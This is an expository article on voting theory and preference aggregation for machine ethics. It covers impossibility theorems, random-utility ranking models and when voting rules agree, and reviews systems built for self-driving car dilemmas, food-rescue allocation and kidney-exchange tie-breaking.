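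Young and Arthur Levenglick showed that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement if its output is a whole ranking. This means that when two groups share a best-fitting ranking, the combined group keeps it. But if the groups agree only on the winner, the combined group can have a different winner, so a machine that uses only the top option loses this guarantee.

Condorcet consistency can also lead to the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying home. Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that this can happen under every Condorcet-consistent rule that returns one winner when there are four or more options. With three options, minimax avoids it if the machine breaks ties by a fixed order.

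Instant-runoff voting can produce the no-show paradox even with three options. Suppose four voters rank the options *a > b > c*, three rank them *b > c > a*, one *c > a > b* and three *c > b > a*. Option *b* has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and *c* then beats *a* by 7 to 4. If two of the *a > b > c* voters had stayed away, *a* would have been eliminated instead and *b* would have beaten *c* by 5 to 4. Those two voters prefer *b* to *c*, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

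Holliday and Pacuit prove that, under Split Cycle, new voters who rank a winner first never make it lose, and new voters who rank a losing option last never make it win. A designer who wants majority winners can therefore promise people that voting will not make their favourite lose, though it may still give them a worse result than abstaining.

### Do the theorems rule out machine ethics by voting?

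Fioravanti and colleagues remark that the impossibility results of voting theory look unpromising for aligning AI with human values, but the conflicts these results describe arise only with three or more options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and a strong form of monotonicity, in which any extra support breaks a tie. His result applies to a car that can only brake or swerve, but not to a food charity choosing among many possible recipients. Even a series of two-way choices can be inconsistent over time if the majorities form a cycle. For example, the machine may choose *a* over *b* on Monday, *b* over *c* on Tuesday and *c* over *a* on Wednesday.

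With more options, the theorems show that problems occur in some profile, but not that they are common. Majority cycles, for instance, are rare in national elections but may be more common in small panels. How much strategic voting matters also depends on the setting. One respondent among millions has little chance of changing the car's choice and doesn't know how the others answered. A member of a small panel has more influence and may know her colleagues' views.

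The same limits apply to any body that combines several people's rankings, such as an ethics committee. A designer could satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship by always copying one person's ranking, but this would ignore everybody else. For most purposes it seems better to give up independence from third options, since what people think of a third option can be informative about the first two.

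The theorems are a stronger objection to the claim that a machine simply does what society wants. The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by "the will of the people" is incoherent. Even if that conclusion goes too far, when the Borda count and minimax choose differently from the same eleven rankings, a designer cannot defend the result by pointing to the rankings alone. She also has to defend the properties of her rule.

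### Ways out and what they cost

One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give up his first condition and consider only profiles that have some common structure. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. For example, suppose three recipients are one, four and eight miles away, and the more distant ones are needier. A stakeholder who cares mainly about a short drive prefers the nearest, one who cares mainly about need prefers the farthest, and others prefer the middle one.

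Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, such preferences rule out majority cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the winner is then the median voter's favourite, the middle one when all the voters' favourites are ordered from left to right. It beats any option to its left because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer it, and they form a majority. The same argument works for options to its right. Choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof, because a voter who reports a false favourite either changes nothing or moves the result away from her true favourite.

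This approach requires people's preferences to be single-peaked, which is less likely when they weigh several criteria. The profile in the Condorcet paradox is not single-peaked under any arrangement of the options, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Discussion before the vote sometimes brings preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern, according to evidence cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fioravanti and colleagues rely on a different restriction, which comes from the way learned models generate rankings.

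Choosing at random can remove any gain from misreporting preferences, without restricting which rankings voters may hold. The machine could draw one voter at random and take her favourite option. It could also give each option a chance proportional to its Borda points. This method belongs to a family of strategy-proof lotteries that Salvador Barberà characterised. Each ballot then adds a fixed set of chances to the options, so a voter does best by giving the largest to her favourite, the next largest to her second choice, and so on.

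In the eleven-voter profile, where *b* had 14 points, *a* 12 and *c* 7, the Borda lottery would pick *c* about 21% of the time, although six of the eleven people rank it last. Drawing a voter at random would pick *c* 18% of the time. Two identical emergencies could also end differently, which would be hard to explain to the people harmed.

Voters could also supply more than rankings, for example by grading each option from "terrible" to "excellent". With an odd number of voters, ordering the options by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions when those conditions are restated for grades, because an option's median grade doesn't depend on the other options. This works only if people use the grades in the same way. If two people have the same view of an action but one calls it "poor" and the other calls it "acceptable", the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings.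 Majority judgment, a refinement of median grading, also fails reinforcement and participation.

Numerical scores face the same problem. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid an impossibility result unless those strengths can be compared between people. Noothigattu and colleagues implicitly make such comparisons when they average voters' weights, because they treat a point on one voter's scale as equal to a point on another's. With a fixed amount of random noise in the model, a voter who answers more consistently gets larger weights and so more influence on the average, whether or not she cares more.

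Richer ballots don't prevent strategic voting either. According to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*, Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers every deterministic procedure for collective decisions, whatever form the ballots take. Any such procedure has a dictator, allows only two outcomes, or sometimes makes a voter's best ballot depend on how the others vote.

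## When do all reasonable rules pick the same option?

Voting rules conflict because voters may hold any combination of rankings. A machine that predicts rankings with a statistical model has to aggregate only the combinations that the model can produce. For two standard models, Noothigattu and colleagues proved that plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule, minimax and Bucklin's rule all accept the same option, the one with the highest typical utility. They conclude that the choice of rule does not matter. This is right for the combinations that the models produce, but a real population's rankings can be quite different.

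### Models that produce rankings

The permutation processes introduced earlier cover every finite set of options because the designer doesn't know in advance which recipients will be open or which manoeuvres a car will have. A process can describe one voter, with probabilities for how confident the designer is in each ranking the voter might have, or a population, with probabilities for the share of voters who hold each ranking.

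A process is consistent if taking an option off the list has the same effect as deleting it from every ranking. Suppose 40% of voters hold *a > b > c*, 20% hold *a > c > b*, 5% hold *c > a > b*, and the rest rank *b* above *a*. If the process is consistent, 65% of voters must prefer *a* to *b* when *c* is unavailable. Real people can violate this, for instance if seeing a third recipient changes how they compare the first two.

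Under some technical conditions, every consistent process can be interpreted in terms of utilities. Each option has a random utility, and sorting the options by utility produces each ranking with the probability that the process assigns to it.

The two models are simple cases of this. In both, every option *x* has a typical utility μₓ, which is the *β · x* of the learning step, and a voter's actual utility for *x* is μₓ plus random noise. The noise is drawn independently for each option from the same distribution.

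The Thurstone-Mosteller process adapts a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Its noise is normal with a variance of ½, so the difference between two utilities has a variance of 1. The share of voters who prefer *a* to *b* is therefore Φ(μₐ − μ_b), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the Plackett-Luce process, the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values. *Leading the field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2014) describes an equivalent way to generate the rankings. A vase contains balls of a different colour for each option, and the number of balls of each colour is proportional to that option's e^μ (if the noise has a scale of 1). Someone draws the balls one by one, and the order in which the colours first appear is the ranking.

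### An example with three options

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* have typical utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. In the Thurstone-Mosteller process, the share of voters who prefer *a* to *b* is Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655. The share who prefer *a* to *c* is Φ(1.0) ≈ 0.841, and the share who prefer *b* to *c* is Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.726. The table pairs each ranking that has *a* above *b* with the ranking produced by swapping *a* and *b*.

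| *a* above *b* | Share | *a* and *b* exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a > b > c* | 41.7% | *b > a > c* | 24.0% |
| *a > c > b* | 18.4% | *b > c > a* | 6.8% |
| *c > a > b* | 5.4% | *c > b > a* | 3.6% |

Option *a* has 60% of the first places, against 31% for *b* and 9% for *c*, so it wins under plurality. It also wins under Bucklin's rule, because 60% is a majority. It has the fewest last places, 10%, so it wins under antiplurality. It wins under Borda with about 1.50 points per voter, compared with 1.07 for *b* and 0.43 for *c*. It beats both other options by majority, so it also wins under Copeland's rule, minimax, Kemeny's rule and the Schwartz rule.

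The Plackett-Luce process gives different shares but the same winner. The balls are in the proportions 2.72 to 1.82 to 1, so *a* comes first with probability 2.72/5.54, or 49%. If it does, *b* comes before *c* with probability 1.82/2.82, or 65%, so about 32% of voters have the ranking *a > b > c*.

Neither process can produce a majority cycle, however many options there are, because a majority always prefers the option with the higher typical utility, and ranking options by a single number can't create a cycle.

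### Three kinds of dominance

The general result depends on a strong relation between options that Noothigattu and colleagues call swap dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking that has *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped. In the table, each share on the left is larger than the one on the right, so *a* swap-dominates *b*.

Fioravanti and colleagues work with two weaker relations, which they adapt from Caragiannis and colleagues:

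- *Pairwise-majority dominance*: at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*.
- *Position dominance*: for every *j*, at least as many voters put *a* among their top *j* options as put *b* there.

If *a* swap-dominates *b*, then *a* also does at least as well as *b* in pairwise majorities and in positions. Every row of the table has at least as many voters on the left, where *a* is ranked above *b*, so adding up each side shows that at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. The two rankings in a row differ only in that *a* and *b* have traded places. Since the ranking on the left gives *a* the better place and has at least as many voters, *a* has at least as many voters as *b* in the top place, the top two places, and so on.

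Pairwise-majority dominance and position dominance do not imply each other. If two voters hold *a > b > c* and one holds *b > c > a*, then *a* beats *b* by 2 to 1. But *a* doesn't position-dominate *b*, because all three voters put *b* in their top two and only two put *a* there. If the rankings are instead *a > c > d > b*, *b > a > c > d* and *c > d > b > a*, then *a* position-dominates *b*, with as many first places, more top-two places and as many top-three places, but two of the three voters prefer *b* to *a*.

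The two weaker relations together do not imply swap dominance. For example, suppose three voters have the rankings *a > b > c*, *a > c > b* and *c > b > a*. Option *a* dominates *b* by majority and by position, but it does not swap-dominate *b* because one voter has the ranking *c > b > a* and none has *c > a > b*.

### Why the highest typical utility wins

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in a Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce process, the winners under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule include an option with the highest typical utility. Monotonicity here also requires that no losing option becomes a winner when voters move a winner up. Plurality and all other positional scoring rules meet these conditions, as do Copeland's rule, minimax and Bucklin's rule.

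The proof first derives swap dominance from typical utilities. Take two utility values, *u* and a lower one, *v*, and leave the utilities of all other options as they are. Either *a* has the value *u* and *b* has *v*, or the other way round. In the Thurstone-Mosteller process, the probability density of the value *u* for option *a* is proportional to exp(−(*u* − μₐ)²). Dividing the density of the case in which *a* has the higher value by the density of the reverse case gives

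exp(2(*u* − *v*)(μₐ − μ_b)).

If μₐ is at least as high as μ_b, the exponent cannot be negative, so this ratio is at least 1. In the example, the outcome where *a* has the value 1.5 and *b* has 0.5 is exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2 times as likely as the reverse. Swapping the two values swaps *a* and *b* in the ranking and leaves everything else in place. Adding up the likelihoods of all combinations of values that produce a given ranking then gives swap dominance. For the Plackett-Luce process with a scale of 1, the same division gives exp((e^μₐ − e^μ_b)(e^−*v* − e^−*u*)), which is also at least 1. Statisticians already knew conditions of this kind, which *Functions Decreasing in Transposition and Their Applications in Ranking Problems* covered in *The Annals of Statistics*.

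It remains to prove that a rule of this kind cannot elect *b* and reject *a* if *a* swap-dominates *b*. Suppose it did so in the example. The left side of the table exceeds the right by 17.7 percentage points in the top row, 11.6 in the middle row and 1.8 in the bottom row. Now change the ballots of exactly these surplus voters:

1. Move *b* up until it is directly below *a*. This only helps a winner, so *b* still wins and *a* still loses.
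2. Move *a* down to the place where *b* started. Option *a* cannot become a winner by this, because moving it back up would then have to leave it a winner, and it was losing before the move.

For example, a surplus voter with *a > c > b* moves to *a > b > c* and then to *b > c > a*. When all surplus voters have moved, the two sides of the table have traded shares, so the new profile is the old one with *a* and *b* exchanged. Since *b* won in the old profile, neutrality requires *a* to win in the new one, but *a* still loses, so the supposition was false. The same moves work in any profile where one option swap-dominates another.

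An option with the highest typical utility swap-dominates all the others, so if it lost, they would all lose too. A voting rule must return at least one winner, so this option must be among the winners.

The theorem doesn't exclude other winners, because even a useless rule that always declared every option tied would satisfy its conditions. For the Borda count and Copeland's rule, Noothigattu and colleagues prove the stronger result that the winners are exactly the options with the highest typical utility.

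Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it picks the same winner in these two models. The option with the lowest typical utility has the fewest first places, so the rule removes it. Because both models are consistent, the remaining options follow the same process without it, and the rule again removes the lowest. In the example, the rule removes *c* first, and *a* then beats *b* by 65.5% to 34.5%.

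The theorem lets a machine decide faster, by calculating each option's typical utility and picking the option with the highest. Without the theorem, the machine would need the share of every possible ranking. Evans and colleagues note that with normally distributed noise, there is usually no simple formula even for the probability that a given option comes first.

### Weaker dominance, and which rules respect it

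Fioravanti and colleagues studied the two weaker relations. They call a rule efficient for a kind of dominance if, whenever it selects a dominated option, it also selects the option that dominates it. A strongly efficient rule never selects a dominated option unless the two options dominate each other. The table lists rules that are efficient on every profile.

| Kind of dominance | Efficient | Strongly efficient |
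|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Schwartz | no rule |
| Position | all positional scoring rules, Bucklin | scoring rules with strictly decreasing weights, such as Borda |
| Swap | all anonymous, neutral and monotonic rules | Borda and Copeland, among others |

Scoring rules respect position dominance because an option's total depends only on how many voters rank it first, how many rank it in their top two, and so on. With three options, let *s*₁ be the number of voters who rank an option first and *s*₂ the number who rank it in their top two. The option's total is (α₁ − α₂)*s*₁ + (α₂ − α₃)*s*₂, plus a constant that is the same for every option. No weight is larger than the one before it, so an option with higher *s*₁ and *s*₂ cannot have a lower total. Plurality is not strongly efficient because its second and third weights are equal, so extra second-place rankings do not raise an option's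 total.

Pairwise-majority dominance is much harder to respect, even for rules that use pairwise majorities. In the nine-voter cycle described earlier, Kemeny's rule and minimax both choose only *b*, although *a* beats *b* 5 to 4. Fioravanti and colleagues find the same failure in the rules of Black, Dodgson, Young, Nanson and Fishburn, which all choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. (In the profile they use against Kemeny's rule, *a* and *b* in fact tie for the win, but their conclusion stands because *d* beats *a* by majority and the rule does not select *d*.) No rule can be strongly efficient under this kind of dominance, because in a cycle of three options each one loses to another and the rule would have to reject all three.

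These failures disappear if the dominance relation ranks all the options in every set, with ties allowed. Fioravanti and colleagues call a permutation process with this property compatible. If majorities never form cycles, at least one option beats or ties with every other, and Kemeny's rule, minimax, the Schwartz rule and the five others select exactly the options that meet this condition. Likewise, if position dominance ranks the options, scoring rules with strictly decreasing weights select exactly those at the top.

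Compatibility makes the rules within each group agree, but the two groups can still choose differently. The eleven-voter profile that opens the discussion of voting rules is compatible with both kinds of dominance. Its majority order is *a*, *b*, *c*, so minimax picks *a*, but its positional order is *b*, *a*, *c*, so the Borda count picks *b*. Agreement between the groups requires a further condition, such as swap dominance, which forces both orders to match.

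Fioravanti and colleagues show that swap dominance holds in more models than the original two. It holds when utilities are independent and come from one of the exponential-family distributions, such as the normal, Poisson, gamma or binomial, and the options differ in only one parameter. The machine then picks the option with the highest value of that parameter, or in some cases the lowest, as with the rate of gamma utilities with a fixed shape.

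Without such a model, the rules often agree, but far from always. For three options and the random electorate described earlier, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* finds that plurality and the Borda count choose the same winner with probability 89/108, or about 82%, but rank all three options in the same order with a probability of only 56%.

### When options disappear

The exact definition of option-set stability allows for ties. Suppose a rule selects some winners from a set *A*, and a smaller set *B* still contains at least one of them. The rule is stable if its winners from *B* are exactly the winners from *A* that remain in *B*.

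The Borda count is not stable in general. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options *x > u > v > y > w* and the other half rank them *y > w > x > u > v*. Counting one ballot of each kind, *x* gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and *y* gets 1 + 4 = 5, so *x* wins. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, the rankings become *x > y > w* and *y > w > x*. Then *y* gets 1 + 2 = 3 points and *x* gets 2 + 0 = 2, so *y* wins.

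For a food charity, this would mean that a delivery goes to a different pantry because two others closed early, even though neither was going to get it. Copeland's rule makes the same switch. Voters split evenly between *x* and *y*, and *x* wins at first because it beats both *u* and *v*, while *y* beats only *w*.

Another example shows that swap dominance alone does not guarantee that plurality's choice stays the same when another option drops out. The shares are 35% for *a > b > c*, 35% for *b > a > c*, and 10% each for *c > a > b*, *a > c > b* and *b > c > a*. Option *a* swap-dominates *b*, and both swap-dominate *c*. Under plurality, *a* and *b* tie with 45% of first places each. When *c* drops out, its 10% goes to *a*, which then wins by 55% to 45%. A machine that had broken the tie in favour of *b* would have to change its choice.

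The Borda count and Copeland's rule are both stable in the Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce processes, because they select exactly the options with the highest typical utility, and those options still have the highest typical utility when others are removed. Noothigattu and colleagues extend this result to any rule that is strongly efficient for swap dominance, applied to any consistent process in which swap dominance ranks all the options.

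Plurality is also stable in the two standard models, although the theorem does not include it. In the counterexample, *a > b > c* and *b > a > c* are equally common, even though *a* is the stronger option. This cannot happen with normal or Gumbel noise. If *a* has a higher typical utility than *b*, every ranking with *a* above *b* is strictly more common than the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped, so *a* has strictly more first places.

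Fioravanti and colleagues' stability theorem also requires strong efficiency and a dominance order that stays the same when options disappear. In a consistent process, majority orders always stay the same, but position orders may change. For example, if one voter ranks the options *a > b > c* and another ranks them *b > c > a*, then *b* is ahead of *a* by position, but the two are tied once *c* is removed.

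### Merging voters can reverse a majority

The agreement theorems apply to a single process. When one such process describes a whole population, everyone has the same typical utilities, and people rank the options differently only because of random noise. This is a very restrictive model of moral disagreement. If one voter cares about need and another cares about distance, their disagreement is not random and would persist if they answered again.

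The learning step allows for this by fitting a separate process to each voter. The designer can then average either the voters' ranking probabilities, which gives the mean profile, or their weights, which gives a single averaged model. Noothigattu and colleagues treat the mean profile as the ideal because it gives every voter equal importance. They saw no straightforward way to find the single process closest to it, so they averaged the weights instead.

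In the earlier example of the pantry and the kitchen, averaging the weights only broke a tie, but it can also overturn a majority. Suppose the typical utility of *a* is 1.5 higher than that of *b* for 60% of voters and 3 lower for the other 40%. In the mean profile, the share preferring *a* is 0.6 × Φ(1.5) + 0.4 × Φ(−3) ≈ 0.56, so *a* wins. In the averaged model, the gap between the options is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3, so *b* wins with a share of Φ(0.3) ≈ 0.62, even though most voters prefer *a*.

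Changing the voting rule would not help, because with two options every common rule picks *a* from the mean profile and *b* from the averaged model. One could defend *b* by arguing that the minority cares twice as much, but that argument relies on intensity of preference rather than majorities or votes. The larger weights may also only reflect more consistent answers.

Noothigattu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for averaging. Among all Thurstone-Mosteller processes, the one with the average weights produces utilities closest to the average of the voters' utilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. However, the average utility of a million voters is a different quantity from the utility of one voter drawn at random, because averaging cancels out the disagreement between voters that makes up the preference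 profile. Even so, the averaged model rarely changed the winner in their tests on the car data.

With three options, merging can also hide a majority cycle. Suppose the voters form three equal groups. The typical utilities of *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, are 4, 2 and 0 in the first group, 0, 4 and 2 in the second, and 2, 0 and 4 in the third. No individual voter's model contains a cycle, but in the mean profile about 65% of voters prefer *a* to *b*, 65% *b* to *c*, and 65% *c* to *a*. The averaged model gives each option a typical utility of 2, so all three tie.

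Averaging does not always help minorities as it did in the two-option example. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) reports that averaging usually gives a minority less than its proportional say, and that the shortfall grows as the two groups' weights diverge. For example, suppose there are two features, both groups have weights of the same overall size, and the choices are spread evenly in all directions. A minority of 40% gets its way in about 37% of the choices on which the groups differ if its weights are at a right angle to the majority's, and in about a quarter of them if the angle is 150 degrees.

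The same paper proves that, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can misreport its own so that the average equals the majority's true weights.

If voters keep their separate models, the rules can pick different options. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) represents voters and options as points in a space. Each voter follows a Plackett-Luce model that tends to rank nearby options higher, so voters at different points can have different typical utilities. A rule's distortion is the largest factor by which the voters' total distance from the winner can exceed the lowest possible total. In a very large electorate, plurality's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, while the bound on distortion for Copeland's rule does not depend on that number.

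Real profiles also differ from what a single process would produce. In a large electorate that followed one Thurstone-Mosteller process, all the common rules would agree on the winner and the order of the rest. In the elections that Boehmer and Schaar collected, the rules usually agreed on the winner, but their full rankings were not strongly correlated. Some of this disagreement must be chance, since the elections were small.

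### Equal spread and independence

Both standard models assume that the noise is equally large for every option. Evans and colleagues examined what happens when it isn't. Suppose three options have the same typical utility and normally distributed noise, but the noise for one option, *b*, has three times the standard deviation of the noise for the others. Every pairwise comparison is an even split, but by their formula *b* gets 43% of the first places and the other two options get 29% each. Because the noise is symmetrical, *b* also gets 43% of the last places.

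If the typical utility of *a* rises very slightly, *a* beats both other options by a narrow majority, so Copeland's rule and minimax pick it. The Borda count also picks *a*. Plurality still picks *b*, the option people are most likely to love or hate. The theorem no longer applies because *a* does not swap-dominate *b*.

This is normal when voters have different weights. In the pantry and kitchen example, the two voters' scores were eight points apart for the distant pantry but only one point apart for the nearby kitchen. The voters disagreed about how much a mile matters, and the pantry's eight miles multiplied that disagreement. Scores for options with extreme features therefore tend to vary more across voters than scores for moderate options, even if each voter's own noise is the same for every option.

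The independence assumption fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a food charity's list contains a pantry and two nearly identical kitchens, and 55% of stakeholders prefer both kitchens to the pantry. These stakeholders rank the kitchens next to each other but split evenly over which is better. Each kitchen gets 27.5% of the first places, so the pantry wins under plurality with 45%.

A Thurstone-Mosteller process with the same pairwise shares gives each kitchen independent noise, so voters in this model often rank the pantry between the two kitchens, which real people can hardly tell apart. Each kitchen gets about 36% of the first places and the pantry 28%, so plurality picks a kitchen. The model's choice may well be better, since it doesn't depend on how many similar kitchens are on the list. But the designer could not claim that every common rule supports it, because plurality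 would pick the pantry if applied to the stakeholders' own ballots.

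## What happened when such systems were built and tested?

Researchers built three systems of this kind in the second half of the 2010s. One decides what a car should do when its brakes fail, one recommends who should receive surplus food, and one breaks ties between possible sets of kidney transplants. The researchers tested them on simulated cases or past records, so the results mainly show whether the software works as intended rather than whether its choices are right.

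### A car with 1.3 million voters

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues presented a system that used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a self-driving car must sacrifice one of two groups. The data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person.

Each option has 23 features. Twenty of them each count one kind of victim, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors or dogs. The other three are the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers learned the weights each voter gave these features and averaged them into a single model.

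They first tested the method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They gave 20 voters weights scattered around a common average, generated noisy answers from those weights, and had the software learn the weights from the answers. They checked whether the Borda count picked the same winner from sets of five options with the learned weights as with the true ones. It did so in 84.3% of cases with 30 answers per voter and in 92.4% with 100. The other rows of the table change one setting at a time.

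| Test | 30 answers per voter | 100 answers per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Adding voters helps because their errors partly cancel out, but adding features makes the task harder because each voter's answers have to determine more weights. The Moral Machine data are harder still, with 23 features and about 14 answers per voter. With fewer answers than weights, many very different sets of weights can usually fit a voter's answers perfectly.

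Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few to model each person accurately, but they expect merging the models to cancel out much of the noise. But merging would not remove errors the models share, such as those that arise if many people care about a combination of features that a weighted sum cannot express.

The researchers could test only the merging step on the real data, because testing the learning step would have required knowing which option would win if all 1.3 million people ranked the options themselves. On each of 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the option that the averaged model scored highest with the winner of a simulated vote. To simulate each vote, they repeatedly drew a random voter and a ranking from that voter's model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The two winners matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those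 with ten.

With two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so averaging went against a majority of the modelled voters in about one case in 55. Averaging can let a minority with large weights prevail, as in the earlier example, but this seems to be uncommon in these data.

This is good evidence that averaging the models changes few decisions. It doesn't show that the models describe the voters correctly, because both winners come from the same models. If a voter's model exaggerates how much she favours younger victims, the mistake affects both winners and the test can't detect it. The test also can't show whether the preferred option is morally right. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether a victim's gender or profession should affect who lives and dies.

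### Twenty-three models for a food charity

The food charity's system has far fewer voters, but Lee and colleagues learned much more about each of them. Over a year, they worked with three staff members of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Everyone except the staff had responded to an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white.

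The people who eat the food, who perhaps had the most at stake, did not take part and so had no models of their own. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how donations are delivered to judge the effects on everyone involved. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

The participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. Lee and colleagues described the type of donation and seven features of each recipient: travel time, number of clients, access to fresh food, local income, local poverty, time since the last donation and number of recent donations. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the clients' race, gender or age.

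Participants could then write their own scoring rule, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Thirteen of them answered another 50 to 100 questions afterwards to update their learned models. Of the fifteen people who completed every session, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose the rule they had written.

The researchers also tested both kinds of model on 50 new questions. Across the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the answers correctly, and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the charity's voter models as roughly 90% accurate, but only seven of these 14 learned models reached that level.

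Some participants chose between models for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He believed that policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers. One of the charity's staff found that her written rule favoured recipients in poor areas, while her answers to individual cases favoured short drives. She chose the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

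These cases make prediction error harder to define. The definition assumes that a person has one true ranking to compare with the model's. If she ranks the recipients differently when writing rules than when judging cases, a model can match one ranking and still be wrong about the other.

### Unequal votes and simulated deliveries

The 23 models have unequal votes in the Borda count. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and the researchers adopted these shares.

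Because there were only three staff members, each of them had about 15 votes out of 100. Each volunteer or representative of a recipient organisation had about three, and each donor about two. The system therefore violates anonymity, the property that everyone's ranking counts equally. Participants gave staff more weight because staff know the whole operation, and donors less because donors have no further role once the food leaves their premises. Nearly all participants, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share of the votes or one tied for smallest.

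Lee and colleagues then applied the system to 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018, and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient organisation got the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation got them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
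| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that distributing food more fairly would mean longer drives, but in the simulation the drives became slightly shorter. Equality alone is easy to achieve, since choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. The system's advantage was that it also sent more food to poorer areas and kept distances short.

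It is less clear how much of this improvement came from voting, because the researchers did not compare the Borda count with another voting rule or with a single participant's model. Two of the features record past donations, so one sensible person's scoring rule might also have spread the food more evenly. The comparison may also favour the system, because the simulation included only some of the constraints the dispatchers faced, such as opening hours and the types of food a recipient accepts.

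The planned tool would show the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each one's Borda score and its average rank in each stakeholder group. Almost all participants liked that a person would make the final choice. One staff member pointed out that a person might know which recipient loves peaches and makes peach pies.

Participants also reacted well to the Borda count. Five liked that it gave every recipient a score, and four associated it with democracy, although the researchers had avoided that word in their explanation. However, three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval may not mean they preferred it to other rules. Seven wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often included none of them. This can happen because a recipient that everyone ranks fairly high can overtake one that only a single group ranks first.

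All participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made both the charity and the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

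These reactions come from a small group of people who chose to take part and spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people who built it. Thousands of voters who only filled in an online survey would not have that reason to think it fair.

### Breaking ties between kidney transplants

Patients who need a kidney often have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such patients trade donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can trade with only one of them, so the other must wait. The standard algorithm maximizes the number of transplants and breaks ties arbitrarily.

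Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgments to break these ties. In surveys that they ran between 2016 and 2017, they first asked 100 people online which features of patients a kidney policy should and should not consider. They kept the three that most people considered relevant: age, health-related behaviour and general health. (They had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular.)

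Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight patient types and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included this type, and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6.4%.

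From the 8,092 answers, Freedman and colleagues estimated a score *p* for each type, using a model in which people choose type *i* over type *j* with probability

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the same predictions for pairs as the Plackett-Luce process. The top score, for a healthy patient, was set to 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people choose the healthy patient with probability 1/1.236, or 81%. The lowest-scoring patient type scored 0.003.

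The algorithm runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second considers only solutions with that many transplants and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The algorithm therefore never passes over a low-scoring patient if including her would allow more transplants.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm matched all eight patient types at about the same rate, but the new one matched the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has blood type AB.

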